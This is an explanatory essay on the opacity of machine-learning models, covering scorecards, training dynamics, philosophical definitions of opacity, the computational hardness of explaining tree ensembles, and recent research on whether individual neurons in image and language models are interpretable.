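# Why complex machine-learning models and large language models resist transparency

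## What does it mean for a model to be opaque?

A machine-learning system is opaque to a person who cannot know or understand what matters about how it reaches its output. Transparency is the opposite, the degree to which a given person can understand how a system works or why it gave a particular output. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, who must discard all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second. Some were considering using neural networks to sort the collisions. Others called the change a nightmare because nobody would be able to say why the network had discarded a given collision.

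### From a scorecard to a language model

In machine learning, a model is a rule that turns inputs into an output. Some models are completely transparent. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three inputs. Everyone starts with 20 points, gains one point for every £2,000 of annual income and three for every year at the current address, and loses 15 for every payment missed in the past two years. The bank lends at 40 points or more. An applicant who earns £40,000, has lived at her address for four years and has missed one payment scores 20 + 20 + 12 − 15 = 37, so the bank turns her down. She can redo the sum on paper and see that without the missed payment she would have scored 52 and got the loan.

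A banker could choose those point values by hand, but in machine learning a program sets them. It compares the model's outputs with known outcomes, such as whether past borrowers repaid, and adjusts the values to reduce the errors. This process is called training, and the values it sets are the model's parameters.

A decision tree replaces the scorecard's sum with a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant's income is above £30,000 and, if so, whether she has missed a payment. Each answer leads to another question or to a decision. A small tree is about as easy to check as the scorecard. A gradient-boosted ensemble is harder to check because it adds up the outputs of hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

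A neural network consists of many small units, its neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a parameter (here usually called a weight), adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve. The curve matters. Without it the layers would collapse into one weighted sum, and the network would be a large scorecard. Training starts from random weights and then repeats a small correction, known as gradient descent:

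new weight = old weight − ε × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

The slope shows whether raising this weight would increase or decrease the error, and the learning rate ε sets the size of the step.

Large language models are neural networks that work on text. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how they are trained. Researchers do not know how to choose good values for billions or even trillions of parameters, so they begin with random ones. They then feed in a vast quantity of text and have the model predict the next word of each snippet. After each prediction, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times.

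### Why reading every parameter is not enough

A developer can have access to everything in a trained network, including every parameter and the output of every neuron for any prompt. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain with an electrode on each neuron, but adds that the numbers are still not an explanation and do not let anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

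A single weight in a network has no fixed meaning, unlike the scorecard's 15-point deduction for a missed payment, which means the same thing for every applicant. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that parameters may interact nonlinearly, so a parameter's contribution depends on the values of others and on the input. He adds that many networks represent abstract properties of their data that do not correspond neatly to individual parameters. Someone who wants to explain such a network's behaviour would then learn more from those representations than from a full list of weights.

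Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, distinguishes two senses of transparency. A neural network is fully transparent mathematically, since anyone with access can inspect all its weights and compute with them. But in general nobody can translate its formula into statements about the thing it models, such as borrowers or tumours, whereas a reader can do this directly with a simple linear formula like the scorecard's. Creel makes the point with images. Someone with the weights could follow an image through thousands of neurons to the final label and still not know why the network got it right or how much each neuron contributed.

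### Opaque to whom?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys brought the idea into philosophy in a 2004 book on computer simulations. He called many simulations epistemically opaque because nobody can directly inspect and check most of the steps between the starting state and the result, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) recounts. Most later writers start from the definition in his paper *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

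A model is opaque only relative to a particular person and what that person needs to know. Zednik illustrates this with a bank's automated risk assessor. A teller needs to know what kind of entry goes in each field and which output to pass on. An engineer who has to repair the system needs to know which internal variables turn the inputs into the risk estimate. A regulator wants to know whether the system complies with privacy and discrimination law. A list of weights might help the engineer but would be useless to the teller.

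The definition relies heavily on the word "relevant". Humphreys says only that what counts as relevant will depend on the kind of process. In his example, a mathematical proof, one reader finds a step essential and another finds it too trivial to mention. The definition is also strict, because a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know *all* the relevant elements. If the bank's reason for choosing 15 points rather than 10 is relevant, then even the scorecard is opaque to the applicant who has just checked it.

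Creel also objects to Humphreys's suggestion that a process too fast and complex to follow would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough to examine each step. She replies that slowing a program down does not solve the problem, because checking some programs by hand would take longer than a human lifetime. Even someone who finished might understand each step without understanding how the steps together produce the result. According to Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys later attributed the difficulty with neural networks to representations that the machine constructs and that people may be unable to interpret.

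In a widely cited 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep its system secret. A person may lack the technical skill to read it. Or, in the words Creel quotes, there may be a "mismatch between mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and the way human beings reason. Disclosure ends secrecy, and education can supply skill, but a skilled engineer with full access still faces the mismatch. Secrecy can also occur without the mismatch. US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder, following Cynthia Rudin, describe it as closed to outsiders because it is proprietary, although its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to understand.

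Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program that someone may lack even with the skill and access to study it. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that lead from input to output. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data. Having one kind does not guarantee having another. For instance, cosmic rays can flip stored bits in a balloon-borne telescope, and studying its algorithm or code would not reveal the corrupted reading.

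Neural networks mainly lack functional transparency. Researchers know the training algorithm because they wrote it, but they cannot state the procedure that training produced. Duede reads Creel's scheme more strictly and holds that networks also lack structural transparency, because nobody can say how the weights implement a procedure without knowing what that procedure is. Creel allows that in smaller networks a person can at least trace how the code runs.

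### The opacity of training

The process that produced a model can be opaque. A researcher may have all the data, know the training rule exactly and record every change in every weight, yet still be unable to explain why training stalled or why it produced one set of weights rather than another. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this learning opacity and distinguish it from prediction opacity, which is ignorance of the patterns that the finished model encodes. They argue that training is a complex dynamical system of the kind natural scientists study, and that it is hard to understand for related reasons.

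One reason a model can be opaque is that small differences at the start can grow. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a formula from population biology that turns each value x into 4x(1 − x) at the next step. A starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53 at the tenth step, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. In neural networks, the exact starting weights matter less than the probability distribution from which researchers draw them. Stein and Raidl cite a 2015 experiment by He and colleagues in which a network converged under one setting of that distribution but not under another. They also cite a 2010 study by Glorot and Bengio that found gaps in test error of up to about 12 percentage points. Practitioners can seldom foresee such effects and often have to guess.

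Feedback between the weights is another source of opacity. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the correct output for an input of 1 is 1. If both weights are 0.5, the output is 0.25, which is too low, so training increases w₁. If w₁ is 0.5 but w₂ is 2, the output is already correct and w₁ doesn't change. How one weight changes depends on the value of the other, and each change alters the slopes that determine the next changes. Stein and Raidl suggest that, in a network of realistic size, this may be why researchers have no workable theory of how individual weights evolve. Researchers rely instead on experiments and statistics, which have familiar problems: experiments that favour the result their designers hoped for, loosely defined concepts, and statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold.

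What a model learns also depends on the content and order of its training data. Bengio and colleagues found in 2009 that a network learning to classify shapes did better or worse on new images depending on when they switched it from simple shapes to varied ones. Koh and Liang (2017) altered a single training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the resulting network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images, which nobody could have predicted by looking at the data.

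A network that did not respond to its data would learn nothing, and Stein and Raidl think the other two properties are just as fundamental. Damping them would change how networks learn. They conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", and that seeking to reduce opacity by any means other than building interpretable systems from the outset "might be a pipe dream".

Feedback alone does not make training opaque, because the scorecard has it too. When its point values are fitted by gradient descent, each correction depends on the current values of the others. Yet with small enough steps and three variables that do not duplicate one another, training arrives at the same scorecard from any starting point. The network differs because it combines feedback with nonlinear curves. Even then, difficulty at the level of single weights does not rule out understanding at a coarser level.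 Stein and Raidl's own example of feedback is a population of predators and prey, where the individual hunts cannot be calculated but a pair of equations describes the two population sizes. They consider the search for a similar coarse description of training promising. Research has also already reduced some of the opacity. Glorot and Bengio linked slow learning to saturated neurons, whose output barely changes when their input does, which gave later researchers a reason to prefer some starting distributions to others.

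The largest gap in Stein and Raidl's argument is between the opacity of training and the opacity of the trained model. Once training stops, the weights are fixed, and a researcher can study them without knowing how training produced them, much as a chemist can analyse a compound without having watched its synthesis. Stein and Raidl say only that understanding training better would "most likely" help us understand the finished model. Their argument gives reasons to expect that training will remain hard to predict in detail, but it does not show that the finished network must stay unintelligible. The argument covers feed-forward networks that learn from labelled examples, and extends to other kinds of model only by conjecture.

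### Five problems that travel together

Opacity means that a model's computations are hard to read and the reasons for its decisions are unclear. Critics of complex models usually list three other faults alongside it: the model can fail without any signal, behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, and reveal private training data. These faults are separate from opacity, and a perfectly readable model can have them. The bank's scorecard, for example, would keep issuing scores without a warning through a recession that had made every one of its point values wrong. A program that judged each applicant by looking up the most similar past borrower would be simple to follow, but it might reveal that borrower's record to anyone who asked the right question. Opacity makes such faults harder to find. Ratti describes networks that sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer by picking up non-medical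 information that someone had left in the image. A scorecard would have listed that information on its own line, with its own number of points.

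## Why is an ensemble of simple trees hard to explain?

Gradient-boosted ensembles and neural networks are opaque for different reasons. Unlike a network's weights, every number in a tree has a fixed meaning. When an applicant meets the conditions on the path to a leaf (an end point of the tree), the ensemble adds a fixed amount to her score, whatever the other trees contribute. The ensemble is hard to explain because it adds together hundreds of these trees, each of which is easy to read by itself.

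### How gradient boosting works

Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, as Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) explain in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*. With squared error, the steps are:

1. Start with the same prediction F₀ for everyone, namely the average outcome in the training data.
2. For each training example, subtract the current prediction from the true outcome. The difference is the residual.
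3. Fit a small tree h_m to the residuals. The program tries the available yes-or-no questions, keeps the one that leaves the least squared error, and does the same within each branch until the tree reaches its maximum depth. Each leaf outputs the average residual of the examples that land in it.
4. Add a fraction ν of the new tree to the model: F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν·h_m(x)
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of trees.

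Here x stands for the inputs and m counts the trees. The learning rate ν is usually well below 1, so no single tree changes the predictions much. The word "gradient" fits because the residual points in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Each tree is therefore a downhill step, as in gradient descent, but it adjusts the predictions rather than weights. For other measures of error, step 2 uses the downhill slope of that measure instead of the residual.

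Suppose a bank wants to forecast what percentage of a loan an applicant will repay. It has records of four past borrowers, allows one question per tree and sets ν to 0.5. The average outcome is 60, so F₀ = 60.

| Borrower | Income | Missed a payment? | Repaid (%) | Residual at the start | Residual after one tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20,000 | yes | 20 | −40 | −30 |
| B | £20,000 | no | 60 | 0 | +10 |
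| C | £40,000 | yes | 68 | +8 | −2 |
| D | £40,000 | no | 92 | +32 | +22 |

The first tree splits borrowers by whether their income is above £30,000, because that split leaves a squared error of 1,088, compared with 1,664 for a split on missed payments. It outputs +20 for borrowers above £30,000 and −20 for the rest. Adding half of each output moves the forecasts to 70 and 50, which gives the residuals in the last column. A split on missed payments now leaves the smaller error, so the second tree uses it and outputs −16 for borrowers who missed a payment and +16 for the rest.

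The applicant from the scorecard example earned £40,000 and had missed one payment. Her forecast is

60 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−16) = 62.

She can check this as easily as the scorecard, but the −16 is the average error that the income tree left among borrowers with a missed payment, rather than a rule about repayment. By the 300th tree, each leaf is a small correction to the total of the 299 earlier trees and means little without them.

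### From two trees to 500

An ensemble might have 500 trees of depth 6. Each tree applies up to six tests in a row and has up to 2⁶ = 64 leaves, so the ensemble has up to 32,000. Each prediction is the sum of 500 leaf values, one from each tree. The applicant could still redo the sum, but her explanation would consist of 500 small numbers and the results of up to 3,000 tests.

The depth of the trees matters more than their number. If every tree asks only one question, the bank can group the trees by the variable they ask about and add up each group:

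F(x) = F₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_n(x_n)

Each g is a staircase-shaped curve for one variable. Five hundred trees about income, address and missed payments then reduce to three graphs, which the bank could print on a page. Explainable boosting machines build on this idea.

This grouping fails with deeper trees. Suppose the second tree in the example could use both income and missed payments. It would match the four residuals exactly, and the forecasts for borrowers A to D would become 35, 55, 69 and 81. A missed payment would then lower the forecast by 20 points at the lower income and 12 at the higher one, instead of by 16 for everyone. No single curve for missed payments can show this difference, which statisticians call an interaction. A coloured grid can show an interaction between two variables, but a tree of depth 6 can combine six, and 20 variables form 38,760 groups of six.

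*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) describes a tree ensemble as dividing all possible inputs into finitely many boxes, with a constant output in each. The boxes can far outnumber the leaves because each box is an overlap of leaves from different trees. Nine thresholds on each of ten variables can produce ten billion boxes.

### What would count as a reason?

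An applicant wants to know what settled her own case and does not need a description of the whole model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies one precise answer, the sufficient reason, which is a set of the applicant's input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. Suppose the bank lends when the forecast is at least 60. In the model with two one-question trees, an income of £40,000 is a sufficient reason for the loan, since the forecast is 62 with a missed payment and 78 without. Unlike attribution methods such as SHAP and TreeSHAP, which divide credit among the inputs, a sufficient reason guarantees the decision.

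A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any one of its values makes it insufficient. It is smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer values. A minimal reason is not always smallest. If income alone settles a case, and address and missed payments together also settle it, both sets may be minimal, but only income is smallest.

A random forest trains each tree on a sample of the data and takes a majority vote. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives an example with three trees that predict heart disease. The patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. One tree votes for heart disease because he has both blocked arteries and chest pain. Another votes against. The third checks circulation, then checks blocked arteries if circulation is good or chest pain if it is poor. He has both blocked arteries and chest pain,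 so this tree votes for heart disease either way. Those two symptoms are therefore a minimal sufficient reason for the prediction. Circulation appears in two of the three trees but does not change the forest's prediction once those two values are fixed, which a reader could not see from any one tree.

A simple procedure finds a minimal reason. It starts with all the applicant's values and frees them one at a time, putting a value back only if the output could then change. In a single tree each check is quick, because a program can follow both branches wherever the tree tests a free variable and see whether all the leaves it reaches give the same output.

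The same check is much harder in an ensemble. To find the lowest possible score, a program has to search for the lowest-scoring combination of leaves that a single applicant could reach. It cannot just take the lowest-scoring leaf of each tree, because one of those leaves may require an income above £50,000 and another an income below £30,000, and no applicant can meet both conditions.

### What complexity theory proves

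Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows with their size. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For coNP-complete problems, a "no" answer is quick to confirm. For example, a single counterexample shows that a set of input values does not fix the output, but showing that it does means ruling out every counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still, with no polynomial-time method even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in one step.

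Barceló and colleagues classified three questions for decision trees, linear models (weighted sums like the scorecard) and neural networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) does the same for tree ensembles, partly using earlier results by Ordyniak and colleagues.

| Question | One tree | Linear model | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
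| Do these values fix the output? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| How few changes would alter the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| How small is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A tree ensemble consists entirely of readable parts, yet it falls into the same class as a neural network on all three questions. Even a single tree can be hard to explain. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) contrasts the two kinds of reason. A program can efficiently find a minimal reason for a tree's output, but no polynomial-time method finds a smallest one unless P = NP, which is commonly believed to be false.

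Izza and Marques-Silva show that majority voting can make a forest hard to explain even when every tree in it is trivial. They start with a logical formula made of n alternatives, such as "a and b, or c and d", and build one small tree for each alternative, which votes yes exactly when that alternative is true. They then add n − 1 trees that always vote yes. A majority of the 2n − 1 trees requires n votes, so the forest predicts yes exactly when at least one alternative is true. Any fast method for recognising the forest's minimal reasons would therefore also solve a logic problem known to be hard.

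So making the trees smaller may not help. Bassan and colleagues prove that all three questions remain hard even when every tree is below some fixed size. Trees that split only once are an exception when the decision is yes or no. Each variable then has its own curve, so a program can calculate the most the score could fall if that variable were free. It fixes the variables with the largest possible falls first and stops when the rest can no longer change the decision. Barceló and colleagues use essentially the same method for linear models.

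An ensemble with fewer trees is easier to explain. For any fixed number of trees, Bassan and colleagues show that a program can check a sufficient reason, or find a minimal one, in polynomial time. However, the exponent in the running time grows with the number of trees. Two trees with 64 leaves each have at most 4,096 pairs of leaves to examine, but 500 such trees have up to 64⁵⁰⁰ combinations, a number with more than 900 digits. They conclude that a few deep trees are computationally easier to explain than many shallow ones. A single balanced tree with about 32,000 leaves would need only 15 questions to reach a decision, while the 500-tree ensemble with the same number of leaves would need up to 3,000. Practitioners still prefer ensembles because a single large tree tends to overfit, learning quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere.

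### How long it takes in practice

These theorems are about the worst case. If the usual beliefs about complexity are right, no method will be fast on every ensemble. But the bank only has to explain the ensemble it uses. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim that computational complexity is the right measure of interpretability, which most definitions tie to human understanding.

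Researchers find minimal reasons with solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical constraints. They translate the trees into constraints, fix the values in the proposed reason and have the solver search for an input that gives a different output. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the reason is sufficient. Izza and Marques-Silva tried this on random forests of 100 trees, with depths from 3 to 8, for 32 public datasets. On an ordinary laptop, each explanation took under a second on average for all but three datasets.

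Counting votes is not enough for boosted trees, because their leaves add different amounts to a class's score. In *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2022), Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues use a solver to look for the largest lead that a rival class could gain. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva timed this method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). The models were built with XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, and had 50 trees per class with a maximum depth of 3 or 4. Finding one minimal reason took 1.5 seconds on average, with a median of 0.27 seconds, and every run finished within the five-minute limit.

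A minimal reason contained a median of eight input values, in datasets that had 27 input variables on average. Changing one well-chosen input was typically enough to alter the prediction. A sufficient reason can be longer because it has to hold for every combination of the remaining inputs, including combinations that no real person would have. A case can also have more than one minimal reason, and the applicant cannot learn from one how the trees combine its values. Small neural networks trained on the same datasets had longer reasons, with a median of 15 values.

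Larger ensembles can take much longer to explain. Hu and colleagues found that XGBoost models for tabular data, with about 400 distinct paths on average, took 0.72 seconds per explanation and never more than 14 seconds. They also trained XGBoost models with between 10,145 and 14,587 paths to recognise handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image dataset. For these models, one explanation took more than an hour on average. For the two slowest, 8 and 13 of the 100 explanations were unfinished after two hours. The 500-tree ensemble described above could have more than twice as many paths, although the number of paths alone does not determine the running time.

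Rounding can make the problem easier. When Hu and colleagues rounded the leaf values of the digit models to one decimal place and used a different solver method, the average time fell to 144 seconds. Test accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. The guarantee covers the rounded model, so a bank relying on it would have to use that model for its decisions too.

Another option is to accept reasons that contain more values than necessary. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2023) propose "tree-specific" explanations in *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Trees*. These explanations are provably sufficient and take polynomial time to compute. Since finding minimal reasons for boosted trees is intractable in general, they cannot always be minimal unless P = NP.

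## Can the individual neurons of a network be understood?

Each tree in a boosted ensemble is easy to read, and the model becomes hard to understand only when it adds hundreds of them together. Neural networks seemed even harder to understand, because for several years much of the field believed that even their individual parts had no readable meaning. A neuron outputs one number, its activation, for each input. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. In early image models this often revealed a recognisable concept, but some neurons responded to things that seemed unrelated.

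The best-known case is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. It responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it in their 2020 paper *Zoom In* as an example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Such a neuron makes the network harder to interpret, because one cannot tell from its activation whether the image contains a cat or a car, and a weight that connects it to a later neuron has no single meaning. In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew that interpretation of the neuron in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

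### How five features fit into two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more internal features than it has neurons by having unrelated features share neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers take to stand for a concept. Elhage and colleagues explored the idea in 2022 using small networks and artificial data. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains it to lay readers using an example in which two neurons represent five concepts.

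Treat the activations of neurons A and B as the two coordinates of a point on a plane. Each feature gets its own direction, and the five directions lie 72° apart, like the corners of a pentagon:

| Feature | Angle | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| car | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| violin | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| bridge | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| tomato | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

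When an image contains only a cat, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. A later layer tests for each feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's coordinates and adding the results. When only one feature is present, this sum equals the cosine of the angle between that feature's direction and the direction of the feature being tested. It is 1 for the cat, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for its neighbours (car and tomato) and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the violin and the bridge. The 0.31 is interference, since the image contains neither a car nor a tomato. The network can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every sum and setting negative results to zero, which leaves 0.69 for the cat and zero for the other four features.

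The scheme fails when two features that aren't neighbours occur together. A cat and a violin together produce activations of 0.19 and 0.59, which give readings of 0.19 for the cat, 0.19 for the violin and 0.62 for the car. After the subtraction, the network misses both objects and detects a car that isn't there. Neighbouring features don't cause this error. With a cat and a car, the readings for both are 1.31 and the other three are negative.

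The error rate therefore depends on how often features appear together. Suppose each of the five appears in 1% of images, independently of the others. Two or more then appear together in about one image in 1,000. About half of those cases are pairs of neighbours, so the network makes a mistake in about one image in 2,000. If it had reserved each neuron for one feature, it would have represented two features perfectly but left out the other three, and so missed something in 3% of images. Overlapping causes few errors when features are rare, but if each feature appeared in half of all images, two or more would appear together 81% of the time. Adding corners also increases the overlap between neighbours, which would reach cos 36° ≈ 0.81 with ten features.

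Neuron A in this example is polysemantic. It outputs a positive number for cats, cars and tomatoes, and a negative one for violins and bridges. The grouping is arbitrary, because the features are independent and any other order around the pentagon would have worked just as well. Researchers who believed in superposition could therefore learn little by studying neurons directly. They first had to disentangle the features, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few internal features.

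The arithmetic above relies on the features being independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that researchers have mostly studied superposition with features that are rare and uncorrelated. Real concepts often occur together. If cats and violins often appeared in the same images, a network would do better to represent them close together, and its neurons would then group things that occur together in the data.

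The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Suppose a network had only two features, placed at 45° and −45° to the axis of neuron A. The features would be perpendicular and so would not interfere, yet neuron A would respond equally to both.

### A V shape instead of cats and cars

In a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata says he had looked at the image grid for neuron 4e:55 hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what one thing it might show. He saw almost at once that it was a V shape, like a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen from an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it.

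A person with enough imagination can find something in common between almost any two things, so a new label proves little by itself. The V shape is better supported because it also fits images outside the original puzzle, including some that don't activate the neuron. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* mentions a dobermann's face and a snail's shell. But the new label doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model has detected a cat. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects both cats and cars, which share the V shape.

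Cammarata now attributes most apparent polysemanticity to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on related functions during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that writes data as letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led him back to "pr".

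If a network has too few neurons, superposition predicts that it will combine unrelated concepts in the same neurons, while generalization predicts that it will represent broader concepts. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones represent broader concepts. For example, a small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific cars. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network, its most confusing layer, which he attributes to the architecture. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he counts 99–100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable.

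Cammarata also thinks that the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 was weak. *Zoom In* showed only one case, where a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later layers to retrieve. He now says that nothing in the later layers reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second example with the right structure.

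The retraining experiment is a real test, although Cammarata himself judged what counted as interpretable. It is weaker evidence about language models because they have to handle far more rare names and facts than an image classifier does, and rare features interfere less with each other in superposition.

### What the 90% counts

Cammarata has audited Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, and calls the audits preliminary. He counts neuron poles, each of which is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can output both positive and negative numbers has two. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

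These percentages depend on how strong an activation must be for the auditor to count it. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so it has several related functions if weak activations count. Cammarata says that the share also depends on what one regards as "one thing", and asks readers to treat it as a rough indication. When he looked only at strong activations in smaller samples that he studied more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

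Several reports compare the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, but the comparison is not like-for-like, as thezvi also warns. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. An explanation succeeded if it captured more than half of the variance in how strongly a neuron activated across different texts. Only 5,203 explanations (1.7%) succeeded. The 2026 audit tested whether a pole has one main job. A neuron could easily pass that test even if no short description captured half of its variance.

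The units of analysis also differ. A neuron with one function when its activation is positive and an unrelated function when it is negative would count as two clean poles in the 2026 work, although it is a single neuron with two functions. Qwen3-32B is also much newer and larger than GPT-2 XL.

Cammarata has since gone back to GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the gap between 1.7% and 70%. Since the model is the same, the gap must come from better tools and a more lenient test, but the two figures do not show how much each contributed.

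Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the lenient test. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he calls the work interesting but says that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata anticipates this objection in the essay. He does not think it matters much whether a neuron has one job or two, and cares more about why the jobs share a neuron. That is a fair answer if the question is whether networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, but it does little to defend the 90%, which depends entirely on how one counts jobs.

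Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells interpretability. IBTimes UK puts its February 2026 valuation at $1.25 billion. Cammarata calls his essay informal and a working hypothesis. It has not been peer-reviewed, as Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University, points out in HeadTopics.

### Predicting what a neuron will do

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on an auditor's judgement. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of the model's groups of neurons, known as experts.

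Tigges and colleagues first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at every token, leaving 320 of 4,096. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2 in natural-logarithm units, this rise would mean the model gave the correct token about 6% less probability on average.

They then examined how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive it on each occasion and which later ones use its output, rather than sorting the texts that activate it by topic. Occasions with similar connections form a "mode". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for almost all of their causal effect. A few had more, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For instance, one neuron for "Colorado" has a rare second mode for "tornado". Both words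 end in "ado", though it is unclear whether that is why they share a neuron.

AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model then tried to predict each neuron's behaviour from its description alone. It could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A harder test involved switching the neuron off, which damages the network's predictions, and then putting back activations that the second model had guessed from the description. The guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A model could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

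A clever but wrong label would fail these tests, so they are better evidence than the audit. The 95% is the least impressive result, because random text seldom mentions Colorado and even a vague description can tell the two kinds of passage apart. The 73% applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that only these matter, because neurons exert most of their influence in roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of their activations. Goodfire published the paper, and Cammarata is one of its five authors.

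Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions by a different method. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. Shone did the work through the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Anthropic published the post on its research blog.

A language model passes a running list of numbers, the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to this stream, multiplied by its activation, so positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with a tool called the Jacobian lens. As thezvi explains in *No Space Like J-Space*, the lens computes how changes in the stream affect the model's eventual outputs on average.

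One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, shows why it helps to look at a neuron's output as well as its inputs. The neuron activates for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have nothing obvious in common, but in both cases the neuron contributes the token "John", which an older automated description of its inputs does not mention.

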